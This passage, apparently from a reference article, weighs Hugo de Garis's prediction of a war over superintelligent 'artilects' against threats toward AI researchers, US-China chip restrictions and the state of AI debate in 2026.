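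De Garis also expected Terran extremists to sabotage companies and murder researchers. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had been involved with the protest group Stop AI. But violence of this kind is older than the forecast. Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, seriously injured the computer scientist David Gelernter with a mail bomb in 1993 as part of his campaign against modern technology. Threats and attacks by individuals only loosely resemble the early steps of de Garis's story, because no organized movement is behind them.

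The closest match to his predictions about conflict is the rivalry between the United States and China. De Garis expected neither country to let the other build more intelligent weapons, and since 2022 the American government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, largely for military reasons. Both countries are trying to build advanced AI, however, whereas de Garis forecast a war over whether to build artilects at all. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, predicts that AI will exceed human ability within a decade or less and immediately disrupt war and strategy.

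No war between supporters and opponents of artilects has occurred. De Garis predicted it for the second half of the 21st century, so its absence in 2026 is not evidence against him. Whether the two camps have formed is a better test, because he expected that to happen as soon as machines came close to human ability. In 2026 machines are close, but most people arguing about them don't fit into either camp.
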